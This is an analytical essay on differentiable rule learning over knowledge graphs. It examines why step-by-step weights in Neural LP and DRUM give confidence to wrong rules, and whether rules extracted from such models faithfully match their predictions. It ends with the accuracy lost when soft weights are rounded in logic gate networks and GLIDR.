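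A fair test of Sadeghian and colleagues' argument would use the same rules to rank the answers twice, once with learned scores and once with counted precision. Their experiments compare DRUM mainly with Neural LP, which also learns its scores. With rules of up to three steps on the Family dataset, DRUM ranked the correct answer first in 91% of cases and Neural LP in 80%. This shows that one way of learning scores works better than another, but it doesn't test whether learned scores are better than counted ones.

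## Why step-by-step weights give confidence to wrong rules

Sadeghian and colleagues designed DRUM to correct a flaw in models that learn one set of weights per step. In such a model, a rule's confidence is a product of weights that other rules also use. If two correct rules differ at more than one step, the model can't give confidence to both without also giving some to rules that mix their steps, and those rules may be wrong.

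### Two correct rules and two wrong ones

In a city with a square street grid, suppose a relation links each corner to the corner two blocks east and to the corner two blocks north. Two rules are correct: east then east, and north then north. East then north and north then east are wrong because both lead to the corner diagonally across the block.

Suppose each correct rule should have a confidence of 0.5. Let p be the weight of "east" at the first step and q its weight at the second, so that "north" has 1 − p and 1 − q. The model then needs

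pq = 0.5 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.5.

Multiplying out the second equation gives 1 − p − q + pq = 0.5. Since pq is 0.5, p + q must be 1. But two positive numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25, so no weights satisfy both equations.

If half the training facts lead east and half lead north, Neural LP's objective is highest at p = q = 0.5, and all four rules get a confidence of 0.25. The answers are ranked even worse than the rules, because both wrong rules lead to the same diagonal corner. That corner scores 0.5 and each correct corner scores 0.25, so the model always ranks a wrong answer first.

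With uneven data, a wrong rule can also have more confidence than a correct one. If 20% of the facts lead east and 80% lead north, the objective is highest at p = q = 0.2:

| Rule | Best confidence if each rule had its own weight | Confidence with one weight per step |
|---|---|---|
| East, east | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| East, north | 0 | 0.16 |
| North, east | 0 | 0.16 |
| North, north | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Each wrong rule now has four times the confidence of the correct rule for going east, although neither wrong rule accounts for any training fact. These confidences accurately describe what the model computes, since it adds 0.16 to the diagonal corner's score for each wrong rule, but they aren't evidence that the data support those rules.

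Allowing weights that don't add up to 1 would not help. The product of the two wrong rules' confidences always equals the product of the two correct rules' confidences, because both products contain the same four weights. So if both correct rules have nonzero confidence, both wrong rules do too.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version for rules of any length. Take two rules R and S with T conditions each and confidences α(R) and α(S), and let d(R, S) be the number of positions at which their relations differ. Their Theorem 1 states that a series of rules R₁, …, Rₘ, also with T conditions, connects the two such that:

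- neighbours in the series R, R₁, …, Rₘ, S differ at exactly one position
- every rule in between has a confidence of at least min(α(R), α(S))
- m is at least d(R, S) − 1.

The proof uses the fact that replacing a relation with the heaviest one at the same step never lowers a rule's confidence. Suppose a model gives relation P weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 at its three steps, and gives Q the remaining weight at each step. The heaviest relations are P, P and Q, which form a rule with a confidence of 0.252.

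Starting from P, P, P (0.168), one replacement leads to this heaviest rule. Starting from Q, Q, Q (0.072), two replacements do, by way of P, Q, Q (0.168). Reversing the second series and joining it to the first gives

P, P, P (0.168) → P, P, Q (0.252) → P, Q, Q (0.168) → Q, Q, Q (0.072).

Confidence never falls as the series moves from either end toward the heaviest rule, so every rule in between has at least as much confidence as the weaker end. The series needs at least one replacement for each difference between R and S, which gives the lower limit on m. The argument doesn't depend on the training data or on how the model found its weights.

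If a knowledge graph has only two meaningful rules, each with three conditions and none in common, Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that the model inevitably learns at least two incorrect rules with "substantial" confidence. But the theorem guarantees only that these incorrect rules get at least as much confidence as the weaker correct rule, which could be as little as 0.001.

The extra rules that come from mixing steps aren't always wrong. If a model learns "mother of a mother" and "father of a father" as rules for "grandparent", it also gives confidence to "mother of a father" and "father of a mother", which are both correct. "Brother of the father" and "brother of the mother" differ at only one step, so a model can learn both as rules for "uncle" without adding any others.

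By the same argument, the second most confident full-length rule always differs from the first at a single step, ties aside. Neural LP's printed rules for where a person married fit this pattern. The two-step rules, with values of 1.00 and 0.24, share "contains" and differ only in whether they use "nationality" or "place lived". In any other two-step rule for this relation, replacing "nationality" with "place lived" at the same step would also multiply the confidence by 0.24, whatever the data showed about that rule.

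### The table of confidences

The confidences in two-step rules form a table with a row for each first relation and a column for each second relation. If every entry is a row weight times a column weight, all the rows are multiples of one row, so the table has rank one. The street grid needs the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which are not multiples of each other, so its table has rank two.

With T steps, the table becomes a tensor, an array with T dimensions instead of two. Rank one again means every entry is a product of one number per dimension. The Family dataset has 12 relations, or 24 with their inverses. DRUM adds an option that leaves the current result unchanged, so a three-step model can also express shorter rules. With 25 options at each of three steps, there are 15,625 confidences, and a rank-one model calculates them all from 75 weights.

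Sadeghian and colleagues don't recommend learning 15,625 separate numbers. They argue that a knowledge graph usually contains too few examples of a relation to determine so many. The rank-one form needs far less data, but only because it rules out most combinations of confidences.

### How far the theorem applies to Neural LP

Neural LP uses memory attention to allow shorter rules, which limits the theorem's scope. A rule that uses every step can arise in only one way, with each step continuing from the one before, so its confidence is a single product of operator weights times a constant shared by all such rules. A shorter rule can arise in several ways, depending on which steps the model skips, so its confidence is a sum of products. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore state the limitation only "for rules with maximum length".

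With four steps, Neural LP could represent the two street-grid rules almost perfectly. The first two steps would go east, the third would start again from the given corner and go north, and the fourth would continue north. The final average would give half its weight to the result of step 2 and half to the result of step 4. But Yang and colleagues allowed only two steps in their experiments on Freebase and WordNet, so two-step rules were the longest possible there.

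Sadeghian and colleagues' main example of a wrong rule comes from the Family dataset. Neural LP's first rule for "C is a son of A" correctly requires C to be the brother of A's son. The second requires C to be A's brother. The third requires a person who is both A's son and C's mother. Sadeghian and colleagues cite Theorem 1 and attribute the second rule's high confidence to the "brother" relation it shares with the first. However, the theorem compares rules of equal length and applies to Neural LP only at the maximum length, while the first rule has two conditions and the second has one.

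Memory attention can nevertheless cause the same error. Suppose the first step finds A's sons, and the final average takes only the second step's result. At the second step, the memory weights are 0.6 for A's sons and 0.4 for A, and the operator weights are 0.7 for "brother" and 0.3 for "child of this mother". Multiplying them gives:

| Starting point of the second step | Brother (0.7) | Child of this mother (0.3) |
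|---|---|---|
| A's sons (0.6) | 0.42, correct | 0.18, impossible |
| A (0.4) | 0.28, wrong | 0.12, correct if the child is a boy |

This table also has rank one, so the model can't give confidence to the two useful rules on one diagonal without also giving some to the two rules on the other. The weights are invented, but they rank the first three rules in the same order as Neural LP's list.

### DRUM's repair

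DRUM adds up L products, each with its own weights. For two-step rules, the confidence of "r then s" becomes

a₁(r) × b₁(s) + a₂(r) × b₂(s) + … + a_L(r) × b_L(s),

where a₁(r) is the weight of r at the first step of the first product, and b₁(s) is the weight of s at its second step. On the street grid, two products are enough. One has a weight of 0.5 on "east" at the first step and 1 on "east" at the second, and the other does the same for "north". All other weights are zero.

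The number of products needed can be smaller than the number of rules. Four good rules for "uncle" are the brother of Y's father, the brother of Y's mother, the uncle of Y's brother and the uncle of Y's sister. A single product that included all four would also include the brother of Y's brother and the uncle of Y's father, who is a great-uncle. Two products avoid this, one combining "brother" with "father" and "mother", and the other combining "uncle" with "brother" and "sister".

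Theorem 2 states that for any set of rules with any confidences, some number of products with suitable weights gives exactly those rules and confidences. The proof uses a separate product for each rule, with the rule's confidence as the weight on its first relation and 1 as the weight on each later relation. Any leftover steps use the option that changes nothing.

This shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Gradient descent could make several products converge on the same rule, or leave one product as a mixture of rules. Sadeghian and colleagues use only three or four products in their experiments, which may be too few for a relation with many unrelated rules.

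The proof also depends on first-step weights that don't add up to 1. *An original model for multi-target learning of logical rules for knowledge graph reasoning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents MPLR, which uses DRUM's sum of products but applies softmax at every step and adds the products without weighting them, so the confidences within each product add up to 1. With two such products, two rules that share no step can each have a confidence of 1, but they can't have confidences of 0.7 and 0.3 unless other rules get the remaining weight.

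### Evidence from rules and predictions

To compare the quality of the rules, Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read the sorted lists from Neural LP and DRUM for the Family dataset. The students did not know which system had produced which list. They looked for the first rule that seemed wrong to them, and the researchers counted the correct rules before it:

| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
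|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

DRUM did better on two relations and equally well on the third. The test is small, covering only three of the dataset's 12 relations, and Sadeghian and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed. Because the count stops at the first error, one bad rule near the top can decide the result.

The comparison also doesn't show that rank caused the errors. As printed, Neural LP's top rule for "wife" requires a person who has a husband and is also somebody's husband. Probably nobody in the data fits this description, so the rule can't have gained its confidence by explaining facts. Its confidence could come from Neural LP's optional rescaling of the memory vectors, if the researchers used it. When a chain reaches no one, rescaling brings the rest of the vector back to length 1, so training doesn't penalize the weight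 on that chain.

Not all of DRUM's rules are logically valid either. Its top rule for "brother" links two people if one is the nephew of the other's uncle, but the two could be cousins.

The prediction results separate the effect of rank more clearly, because Sadeghian and colleagues tested DRUM with one product and with four. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct answer first, in percent:

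| | Neural LP | DRUM, one product | DRUM, four products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, up to 2 steps | 86 | 86 | 89 |
| Family, up to 3 steps | 80 | 85 | 91 |
| UMLS, up to 2 steps | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| UMLS, up to 3 steps | 58 | 63 | 66 |
| Kinship, up to 2 steps | 48 | 34 | 44 |
| Kinship, up to 3 steps | 46 | 43 | 46 |

Four products did better than one in every row, by 1 to 10 percentage points. This supports the objection, but the model with four products also has four recurrent networks instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the additional parameters.

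DRUM's advantage over Neural LP has other causes as well. On UMLS with up to three steps, DRUM with a single product already gains five of the eight points over Neural LP, although it has the same restriction on rank. Unlike Neural LP, its recurrent network reads the steps in both directions, and it handles shorter rules differently. On Kinship, Neural LP did better than DRUM with four products when both used up to two steps, and they did equally well with up to three steps.

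Longer rules helped more than additional products on FB15K-237, a collection of general facts that Yang and colleagues call FB15KSelected. DRUM with three products and up to two steps ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 37.3% of questions, compared with 36.2% for Neural LP. Allowing a third step raised DRUM's result to 51.6%.

MPLR provides some evidence that more products don't fully solve the problem. The two absurd rules in its list for "uncle" are "the mother of Y's brother" and "the sister of Y's brother". Both share "Y's brother" with a correct rule, "the uncle of Y's brother". But no correct rule for "uncle" starts with "the mother of", so mixing correct rules can't explain why "mother" has any weight there.

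### One weight for each whole rule

*Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) treats every chain that can occur in the knowledge graph as a separate relation and learns a single mixture over all the chains, without multiplying step weights. Each rule then has its own weight, as Yang and colleagues originally wanted before they exchanged the sum and the product. The paper reports that a mixture over whole chains predicts missing facts better than a mixture at each step.

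The drawback is the number of possible chains. The paper uses rules with up to five conditions on WN18RR, a collection of facts about English words that contains 11 relations. Even without inverses, those relations could form 161,051 different five-step chains, although many may never occur in the data.

*Logical Neural Networks for Knowledge Base Completion with Embeddings & Rules* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) describes two types of rules in logical terms. A conjunction of disjunctions has the form "(east or north) and then (east or north)". A disjunction of conjunctions has the form "(east and then east) or (north and then north)". Both include the two correct street-grid rules, but the first also allows wrong combinations such as "east and then north". This difference remains even without the weights, so extracting a rule from a step-by-step model doesn't necessarily remove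 the wrong combinations.

GLIDR, a system from 2025, shows the problem in its rule for "niece", which requires an "aunt or uncle" who is also somebody's brother. Johnson and colleagues write that the model seems to be "splitting the difference" between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts. To extract a rule, they select relations at each position, starting with the highest weight, until they reach a chosen share of the total weight. A larger share keeps more alternatives but makes the rule harder to interpret. None of the extraction methods they tried worked best for every rule.

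## Whether the extracted rules predict what the model predicts

A list of rules explains a trained model only if both derive the same facts from the data. Papers on rule learning often claim that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, object that these papers usually justify the claim only by reading through the rules. They found that Neural LP's extracted rules can derive facts the model doesn't predict and miss facts it does predict. This can happen even if every rule is correct, so it is a separate problem from the wrong rules that step-by-step weights produce.

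### Two thresholds

Neural LP scores and ranks candidates, whereas an ordinary rule either derives a fact or doesn't. To compare them, Tena Cucala and colleagues add a prediction threshold, β, and count a fact as predicted if its score is higher than β. They keep each rule whose confidence is higher than an extraction threshold, γ. They then drop the confidences, which leaves an ordinary Datalog program that derives a fact whenever the conditions of at least one rule hold.

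A set of rules is **sound** for a model if, on every possible knowledge graph, the model predicts every fact the rules derive. It is **complete** if, on every such graph, the rules derive every fact the model predicts. Tena Cucala and colleagues call rules that are both sound and complete **faithful**. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an empty set of rules is sound for any model.

### One path or two

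Suppose a model that suggests diagnoses has learned this rule with a confidence of 0.3:

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z) ∧ diagnose(Z, Y)

The rule gives a person the same diagnosis as someone they have been in contact with. Its confidence is 0.3, and the prediction threshold is 0.5. Neural LP adds the confidence once for each path, which here means once for each flu patient the person has been in contact with. Alice has been in contact with one, so her score for flu is 0.3 and the model doesn't predict it. Carol has been in contact with two, so her score is 0.6 and the model predicts flu.

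With an extraction threshold of 0.2, the rule stays in the list and derives flu for both women, but the model doesn't predict flu for Alice. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule drops out and nothing explains Carol's diagnosis. No other threshold helps, because any value below 0.3 keeps the rule and any higher value removes it. The model's prediction depends on the number of matching paths, while an ordinary rule only checks whether at least one exists.

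Two weak rules can cause a similar mismatch even when each has only one path. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and has been in contact with a flu patient. Suppose the symptom rule and the contact rule each have a confidence of 0.3. Flu then scores 0.6 and tuberculosis 0.3, so the model predicts only flu. Extracting both rules would add a tuberculosis diagnosis that the model does not make, and extracting neither would leave the flu diagnosis unexplained.

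Datalog can handle this second case with a longer rule that requires both the symptom and the contact. Neural LP's recovery algorithm returns only single chains, so it never produces such a rule.

The algorithm can also miss predictions because it lists the same rule more than once. If a rule appears twice, each time with a confidence of 0.3, one path gives a score of 0.6, but the algorithm drops both entries because each is below 0.5. Adding up the confidences of duplicate entries before applying the threshold solves this. DRUM's published extraction method has a similar flaw. When a short rule arises in several ways, the method lists the largest of the resulting confidences, while the model uses their sum.

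### What a threshold can and cannot guarantee

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. Each extracted rule has a confidence above β, so a single matching path is enough to raise the score above β, and no other rule can lower the score because no weight is negative.

A lower extraction threshold can also give sound rules. For example, if a model's rules have confidences of 0.6 and 0.1, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 select the same rule. But the researchers construct a model for which every extraction threshold below β gives unsound rules.

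The guarantee allows very few rules when the prediction threshold is high, because Neural LP's confidences for one relation add up to 1. At most one of them can exceed 0.5, and at most nine can exceed 0.1.

It also doesn't cover Neural LP's optional rescaling of the memory vectors, which the formal analysis leaves out. Suppose one single-relation rule has nearly all the confidence and leads from a given entity to nine others. After rescaling, each of the nine scores about 0.33. If both thresholds are 0.5, the extracted rule derives nine facts, but the model predicts none of them.

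Completeness is harder to achieve. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that, for some Neural LP models, no Datalog program is faithful. So no method that extracts ordinary rules, including the published one, can be faithful to those models.

Carol's case shows how the proof works. Suppose her two contacts with flu are Ben and Eve, and a Datalog program derives her diagnosis from these facts. If Eve's name is then replaced with Ben's throughout the graph, the two paths merge into one, but every fact the program used is still there under the new name, so it still derives flu for Carol. But the model's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so it no longer predicts flu. The program is therefore either unsound on the merged graph or incomplete on the original one. A program could avoid this for Eve by including her name in a rule, but it can include only finitely many names, and the proof can use someone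 whose name isn't included.

The theorem states only that such models exist, but the argument applies to almost any model trained with softmax. Softmax gives every two-step chain a confidence above zero. If that confidence is below the prediction threshold, one path is too few for a prediction, but some larger number is enough. If the weights were exactly one-hot and the threshold were 0.5, one path along the chosen chain would be enough and no other chain would count, so a single rule would be faithful. A model with a confidence of 0.98 on one chain comes close to this. Another chain with a confidence of 0.01 would need 51 paths to cause a prediction by itself, and a sparse graph may never contain that many.

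### How many predictions the rules cover

A list of rules could be incomplete in theory and still cover most predictions in practice. To check this, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained three-step Neural LP models on 12 benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237, WN18RR and NELL-995 (facts gathered from the web). They set the two thresholds to the same value, which gives the longest list that their theorem guarantees to be sound. They applied the model and the rules to each test graph and compared how many facts each produced.

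On the FB15K-237 benchmarks, the rules derived between 1% and 4.2% of the facts the model predicted at a threshold of 0.001, and at most 0.14% at a threshold of 0.1. The researchers report that the rules often derived less than 3% on the NELL-995 benchmarks too, and typically 5% to 30% on WN18RR. At a threshold of 0.5, the rules derived 0.0% on all 12 benchmarks.

Coverage is so low because a rule's confidence is the product of many weights, seven for a full-length rule in a three-step model. If each weight is 0.5, the confidence is about 0.008. Such a rule would need more than 60 paths to raise a score above 0.5, so most predictions at that threshold must combine many paths, many rules or both.

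These percentages depend on turning Neural LP into a yes-or-no predictor, but Yang and colleagues used it only to rank candidates. A short list of rules might still put the right candidate near the top. However, leaving out path counts can also change a ranking. If Alice and Carol were candidates for the same question, the model would rank Carol first, while the unweighted rule would score them equally.

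### Replacing sums with maximums

Tena Cucala and colleagues also changed the model so that a faithful list of rules always exists. Their version, max-Neural-LP, takes the maximum wherever Neural LP adds, whether over paths, relations or earlier results. A fact's score is then the highest confidence among the listed rules whose conditions hold. Carol scores 0.3, like Alice, however many flu patients she has met. A patient with a fever and an infected contact also scores 0.3.

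A fact's score now exceeds the prediction threshold exactly when some matching rule's confidence does. So if the extraction threshold has the same value, Neural LP's original recovery algorithm returns rules that are sound and complete. Each prediction is also simple to explain, because one extracted rule is enough to derive it.

To compare accuracy, the researchers tested both models on equal numbers of true and false facts, using for each model the prediction threshold that worked best on separate validation data:

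| Accuracy (%) | Model | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | Neural LP | 44.6 | 46.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| | max-Neural-LP | 38.0 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| NELL-995 | Neural LP | 32.0 | 57.6 | 60.6 | 51.1 |
| | max-Neural-LP | 33.5 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| WN18RR | Neural LP | 28.7 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 26.7 |
| | max-Neural-LP | 30.9 | 26.8 | 17.0 | 28.5 |

The max version did better on nine of the 12 benchmarks, and training took about as long. Tena Cucala and colleagues conclude that faithful rules don't require sacrificing performance.

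The results for WN18RR are weak evidence for this. A model that rejected every fact would score 50%, and both models scored lower on all four versions. Many of the true facts connect entities more than three steps apart, which neither model can reach, while the false facts all connect entities within three steps. Neural LP came close to 50% on the second version mainly because it predicted very little. It predicted only 0.9% of the true facts, compared with 7.7% for the max variant.

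An exact list of rules can also be very long. The best prediction threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001, so a faithful list has to include every rule with a confidence above that. Since the confidences add up to 1, the list could have almost 100,000 entries for a single relation.

### Rules that count paths

Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to DRUM, which adds up several products of step weights. Its scores also depend on path counts. The same two theorems hold for DRUM, so a high enough extraction threshold guarantees soundness, but for some DRUM models no ordinary Datalog program is faithful. In their experiments, the rules extracted with equal thresholds derived less than 7% of the facts DRUM predicted, even with thresholds as low as 0.0001.

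Instead of changing the model, one can use a richer kind of rule. Wang and colleagues add conditions which require two variables to stand for different entities. The model's treatment of Carol then becomes

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z₁) ∧ diagnose(Z₁, Y) ∧ contact(X, Z₂) ∧ diagnose(Z₂, Y) ∧ Z₁ ≠ Z₂.

This rule applies to anyone who has met at least two flu patients. It no longer applies by mistake when Eve's name is replaced with Ben's, because Z₁ and Z₂ would then be the same person.

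Wang and colleagues prove that a finite set of such rules can represent any DRUM model exactly. A graph can contain any number of paths, but a rule never needs to include more paths for one chain than it takes for that chain alone to exceed the prediction threshold β. For a chain with a weight φ above zero, that number is the whole part of β/φ, plus one, so a weight of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 give 2. The method tries every combination of path counts up to these limits and writes a rule for each combination whose total exceeds the threshold. The same construction should work for Neural LP without rescaling, because its scores have the same form.

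The resulting rules can be unreadable. With a weight of 0.008 and a threshold of 0.5, a rule for a two-step chain would contain 63 copies of the chain and 1,953 conditions to keep the copies distinct. There are also far too many combinations to list. The 24 relations of the Family dataset, counting inverses, form 576 two-step chains. If each chain can have zero, one or two paths, there are more than 10²⁷⁴ combinations.

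Wang and colleagues offer a faster method for a fixed graph. For each fact that DRUM predicts on the graph, the method collects all paths between the two entities, up to the maximum length, and turns them into one rule. The rules are sound on every graph and derive all the predictions on this one, but they may miss predictions on other graphs. Extraction took under 21 seconds on 11 of 12 benchmarks. On the other, which contains a few entities with very many connections, it took up to 170 seconds and found as many as 1,544,589 paths. A rule built this way is close to a record of one calculation, and it can be too long to serve as a general statement about the relation.

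### The price of simpler rules

Wang and colleagues also propose two restricted versions of DRUM. SMDRUM takes the strongest matching chain within each product and adds up the results across products. MMDRUM takes the maximum across products as well. Suppose a model has two products. One gives 0.3 to the contact rule and the other gives 0.3 to the symptom rule, and no other rule matches. The scores for flu are then:

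| Evidence | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One infected contact | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two infected contacts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One infected contact and a fever | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

SMDRUM can combine different kinds of evidence but can't count paths within a product. Its faithful rules contain at most one chain from each product and need no conditions that keep variables distinct. MMDRUM's faithful rules are single chains, so it can't learn, for example, that people who were born in a country and live there are its citizens.

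Wang and colleagues compared the models with two steps and three products on the same 12 benchmarks and on Family. The figures for each of the three larger collections are averages over its four versions.

| Accuracy (%) | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| NELL-995 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| WN18RR | 75.3 | 66.6 | 58.1 |
| Family | 90.2 | 90.4 | 93.1 |

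The difference between MMDRUM and DRUM varies widely across datasets. MMDRUM scores 17 points lower on WN18RR but does better on Family. Nearly all of its loss on NELL-995 comes from one version, where DRUM scores 87.0% and MMDRUM scores 59.5%. On the second version of WN18RR, all of DRUM's predictions were correct, compared with 57.3% of MMDRUM's, although the two models found similar shares of the true facts. Path counts and combinations of rules apparently helped DRUM reject false facts there. This result is less favourable to maximums than the one for max-Neural-LP.

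The restrictions don't shorten training. On the largest benchmark, three-step versions of all three models took between 10 and 11 hours to train. The models differ mainly in how long it takes to extract exact rules. Extraction from MMDRUM took less than 10 seconds on every benchmark. The search can stop following a partial chain as soon as its confidence falls below the threshold, because multiplying by further weights can't raise it. For SMDRUM, exact extraction with three steps and three products was still running after three hours on the smallest FB15K-237 benchmark, so Wang and colleagues used a partial search instead. They found that many of the longer rules from SMDRUM on Family were irrelevant, which suggested overfitting.

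An extracted rule can match the model's predictions and still be false. One three-step MMDRUM model learned, with a score of 0.985, that a man is Y's uncle if he is the brother of the mother of Y's mother. That man is Y's great-uncle. The extraction is correct because the model does make this prediction, and anyone who reads the rule can see the mistake.

Researchers have since looked for such guarantees in graph neural networks, which pass information between connected entities. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports trained networks for which no sound Datalog rules exist. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extracts faithful rules from a restricted class of networks and finds that the restriction either lowers performance slightly or improves it. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation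 Graph Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks with good test results had still learned some nonsensical rules.

### Keeping the weights and the path counts

A defender of Neural LP could reply that these results concern rules without their confidences, which Yang and colleagues never proposed to discard. That reply is mathematically correct. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that, without rescaling, the full list of rules with its confidences and path counts reproduces every score exactly, including the 0.3 for Alice and the 0.6 for Carol. Path counting also has precedent in logic. Database researchers have studied versions of Datalog that record how many times a fact follows from the data, as *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) explains.

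The list has to say how to combine the rules, because the confidences alone don't determine a score. *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) gives an example in which two methods score the same candidate differently from the same rules. Taking the highest confidence among the rules gives 0.64. Noisy-or, which treats the rules as independent and calculates the chance that at least one of them is right, gives 0.88. For two rules with a confidence of 0.3 and one path each, the maximum is 0.3, noisy-or gives 0.51, and Neural LP's sum gives 0.6. With a prediction threshold of 0.5, the fact counts as predicted under noisy-or and the sum, but not under the maximum.

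With the full list of rules, the method and the graph, a reader can recalculate any score and see how much each rule contributed. For example, if a candidate has one path under a rule with a confidence of 0.3 and 40 paths under a rule with a confidence of 0.01, its score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The second rule contributes more, although its confidence is 30 times lower. The reader can also work out which facts would have to change for the prediction to disappear.

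A reader can't conclude from a single rule in the list that the model predicts a fact whenever the rule's conditions hold, unless the rule's confidence exceeds the prediction threshold. A rule with low confidence can still be important, depending on how many paths the graph contains. The same confidence can have little effect on one graph and decide most predictions on another.

Published lists usually contain only the top few rules, so the exact equality no longer holds. Even if the missing rules have only a tenth of the total confidence, they can contribute most of a candidate's score if they supply many paths. Dividing the confidences by the largest one, as Yang and colleagues do, causes another problem for readers who apply a threshold. If the contact rule's 0.3 is the largest confidence, it appears in print as 1.00, and a reader who compares that with the threshold of 0.5 would wrongly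 expect the model to predict flu for Alice. Dividing the threshold by 0.3 as well gives 1.67, so one path is again too few and two are enough.

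## What is lost when soft weights are rounded

The relaxation reading predicts that rounding the weights to 1 and 0 should change the model's performance little, because the fractions only helped training find a single choice. Researchers call the difference in performance between a soft model and its rounded version the **discretisation gap**. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) defines it as the rounded model's average error minus the soft model's, so a negative gap means that rounding helped. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) measures the absolute difference in accuracy, which doesn't show whether rounding helped or hurt.

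Take a model with a weight of 0.55 on an option that leads to the value 10 and 0.45 on one that leads to 20. Its soft output is 14.5. Rounding turns the weights into 1 and 0 and the output into 10. Whether that is a loss depends on the correct output:

| Correct output | Error of the soft model | Error after rounding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 14.5 | 0 | 4.5 | +4.5 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 10 | +4.5 |

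In the first row, the 0.45 was left over from training, as it would be under the relaxation reading. In the second, the right answer requires mixing both options. In the third, the model gave more weight to the wrong option, and the soft weights reduced the error. A nearly even split doesn't guarantee a large gap, since there would be no gap if both options led to 10.

### Logic gate networks

Differentiable logic gate networks directly test what is lost in rounding, because the finished network has to consist of plain logic gates, which run fast on simple hardware. Each neuron receives two values and ends up with one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as "and" or "or". During training, it computes all 16 and averages the results with softmax weights. Its inputs can lie between 0 and 1 at this stage, so each gate has a smooth version, which for "and" is the product of the inputs.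 After training, the designers keep only the gate with the highest weight in each neuron.

A neuron with a weight of 0.55 on "and" and 0.45 on "or" outputs 0.45 for the inputs 1 and 0, while the rounded neuron outputs 0. Such differences can grow from layer to layer. If an "or" gate in the next layer receives two values of 0.45, it outputs 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.70. In the rounded network, it receives two zeros and outputs 0.

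According to Gerlach, Kim (2026) splits the gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing each mixture of gates with its top gate. The computation gap comes from running those top gates on exact zeros and ones instead of values in between.

Yousefi and colleagues report that rounding lowers accuracy by about 3% in networks trained the usual way. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with 12 layers of 256,000 neurons each. The drop was larger in deeper networks, where it also took longer to shrink during training. It was small on handwritten digits and similarly simple images.

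Yousefi and colleagues combine Gumbel noise with the straight-through estimator, so each neuron runs a single gate during training, as it will in the finished network. They report that this cut the gap by 98%, which would reduce a gap of 3 points to 0.06. Training was up to 4.5 times faster. When they kept the noise but trained on soft mixtures, accuracy rose slightly faster, but the gap was larger.

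They also offer an explanation for the effect of the noise. With noise in the scores and a temperature of τ, the average training error is approximately

error without noise + (π²/12τ²) × curvature,

where the curvature says how sharply the error bends as the scores change. Training then prefers solutions around which the error is flat, and there a change in the weights, such as rounding, does less harm. However, the formula leaves out terms of order 1/τ³, which are negligible only at high temperatures. At a temperature of 0.1, which Yousefi and colleagues give as an example of strong smoothing, 1/τ³ is ten times as large as 1/τ². The measured gaps are better evidence for the method than this argument.

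The idea of flattening the error before rounding comes from the automated design of networks. DARTS, which also rounds its softmax weights at the end, had the same problem. Yousefi and colleagues cite a later version, Smooth DARTS, in which Chen and Hsieh disturbed the weights during the search so that the result would tolerate changes to them. Designers of such networks can also retrain the remaining operations after rounding so that the network can adapt. Logic gates can't be retrained this way because they contain no adjustable numbers.

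In DARTS, the operation with the highest weight may not be the best choice. According to Gerlach, Ruochen Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that an operation's weight need not reflect how much the operation contributes to the network's performance. They proposed disturbing the operations and measuring the effect on the task instead.

### GLIDR and the cost of extracting rules

GLIDR can run in a soft setting, where each position in a rule has a weighted mixture of relations, or in a hard setting, where the weights are 1 or 0 and encode a definite rule. To convert soft weights to hard ones, Johnson and colleagues keep the relations with the highest weights at each position, up to a chosen share of the total weight.

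The tests used a share of 0.25. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the first relation already exceeds that share, so the method gives the same result as hardmax. With four relations at 0.2 and two at 0.1, it keeps two of the four and joins them with "or". The options also include a condition that is always true, which lets the model leave a position empty. If that option is among those kept, the extraction drops the whole condition, even if another relation has more weight.

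Johnson and colleagues trained GLIDR ten times on each of three collections, with eight rules per relation, and compared the soft model with the extracted rules. The table gives average percentages:

| | Hits@1, soft | Hits@1, extracted | Hits@10, soft | Hits@10, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2 | 68.4 | 95.6 | 72.4 |
| Kinship | 73.5 | 61.7 | 93.1 | 78.3 |
| UMLS | 87.8 | 71.2 | 95.2 | 87.0 |

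Extracting rules from the soft model lowered Hits@1 by 12 to 25 points. The scores also varied more between training runs. On Family, the standard deviation of Hits@1 rose from 0.67 to 4.75 points.

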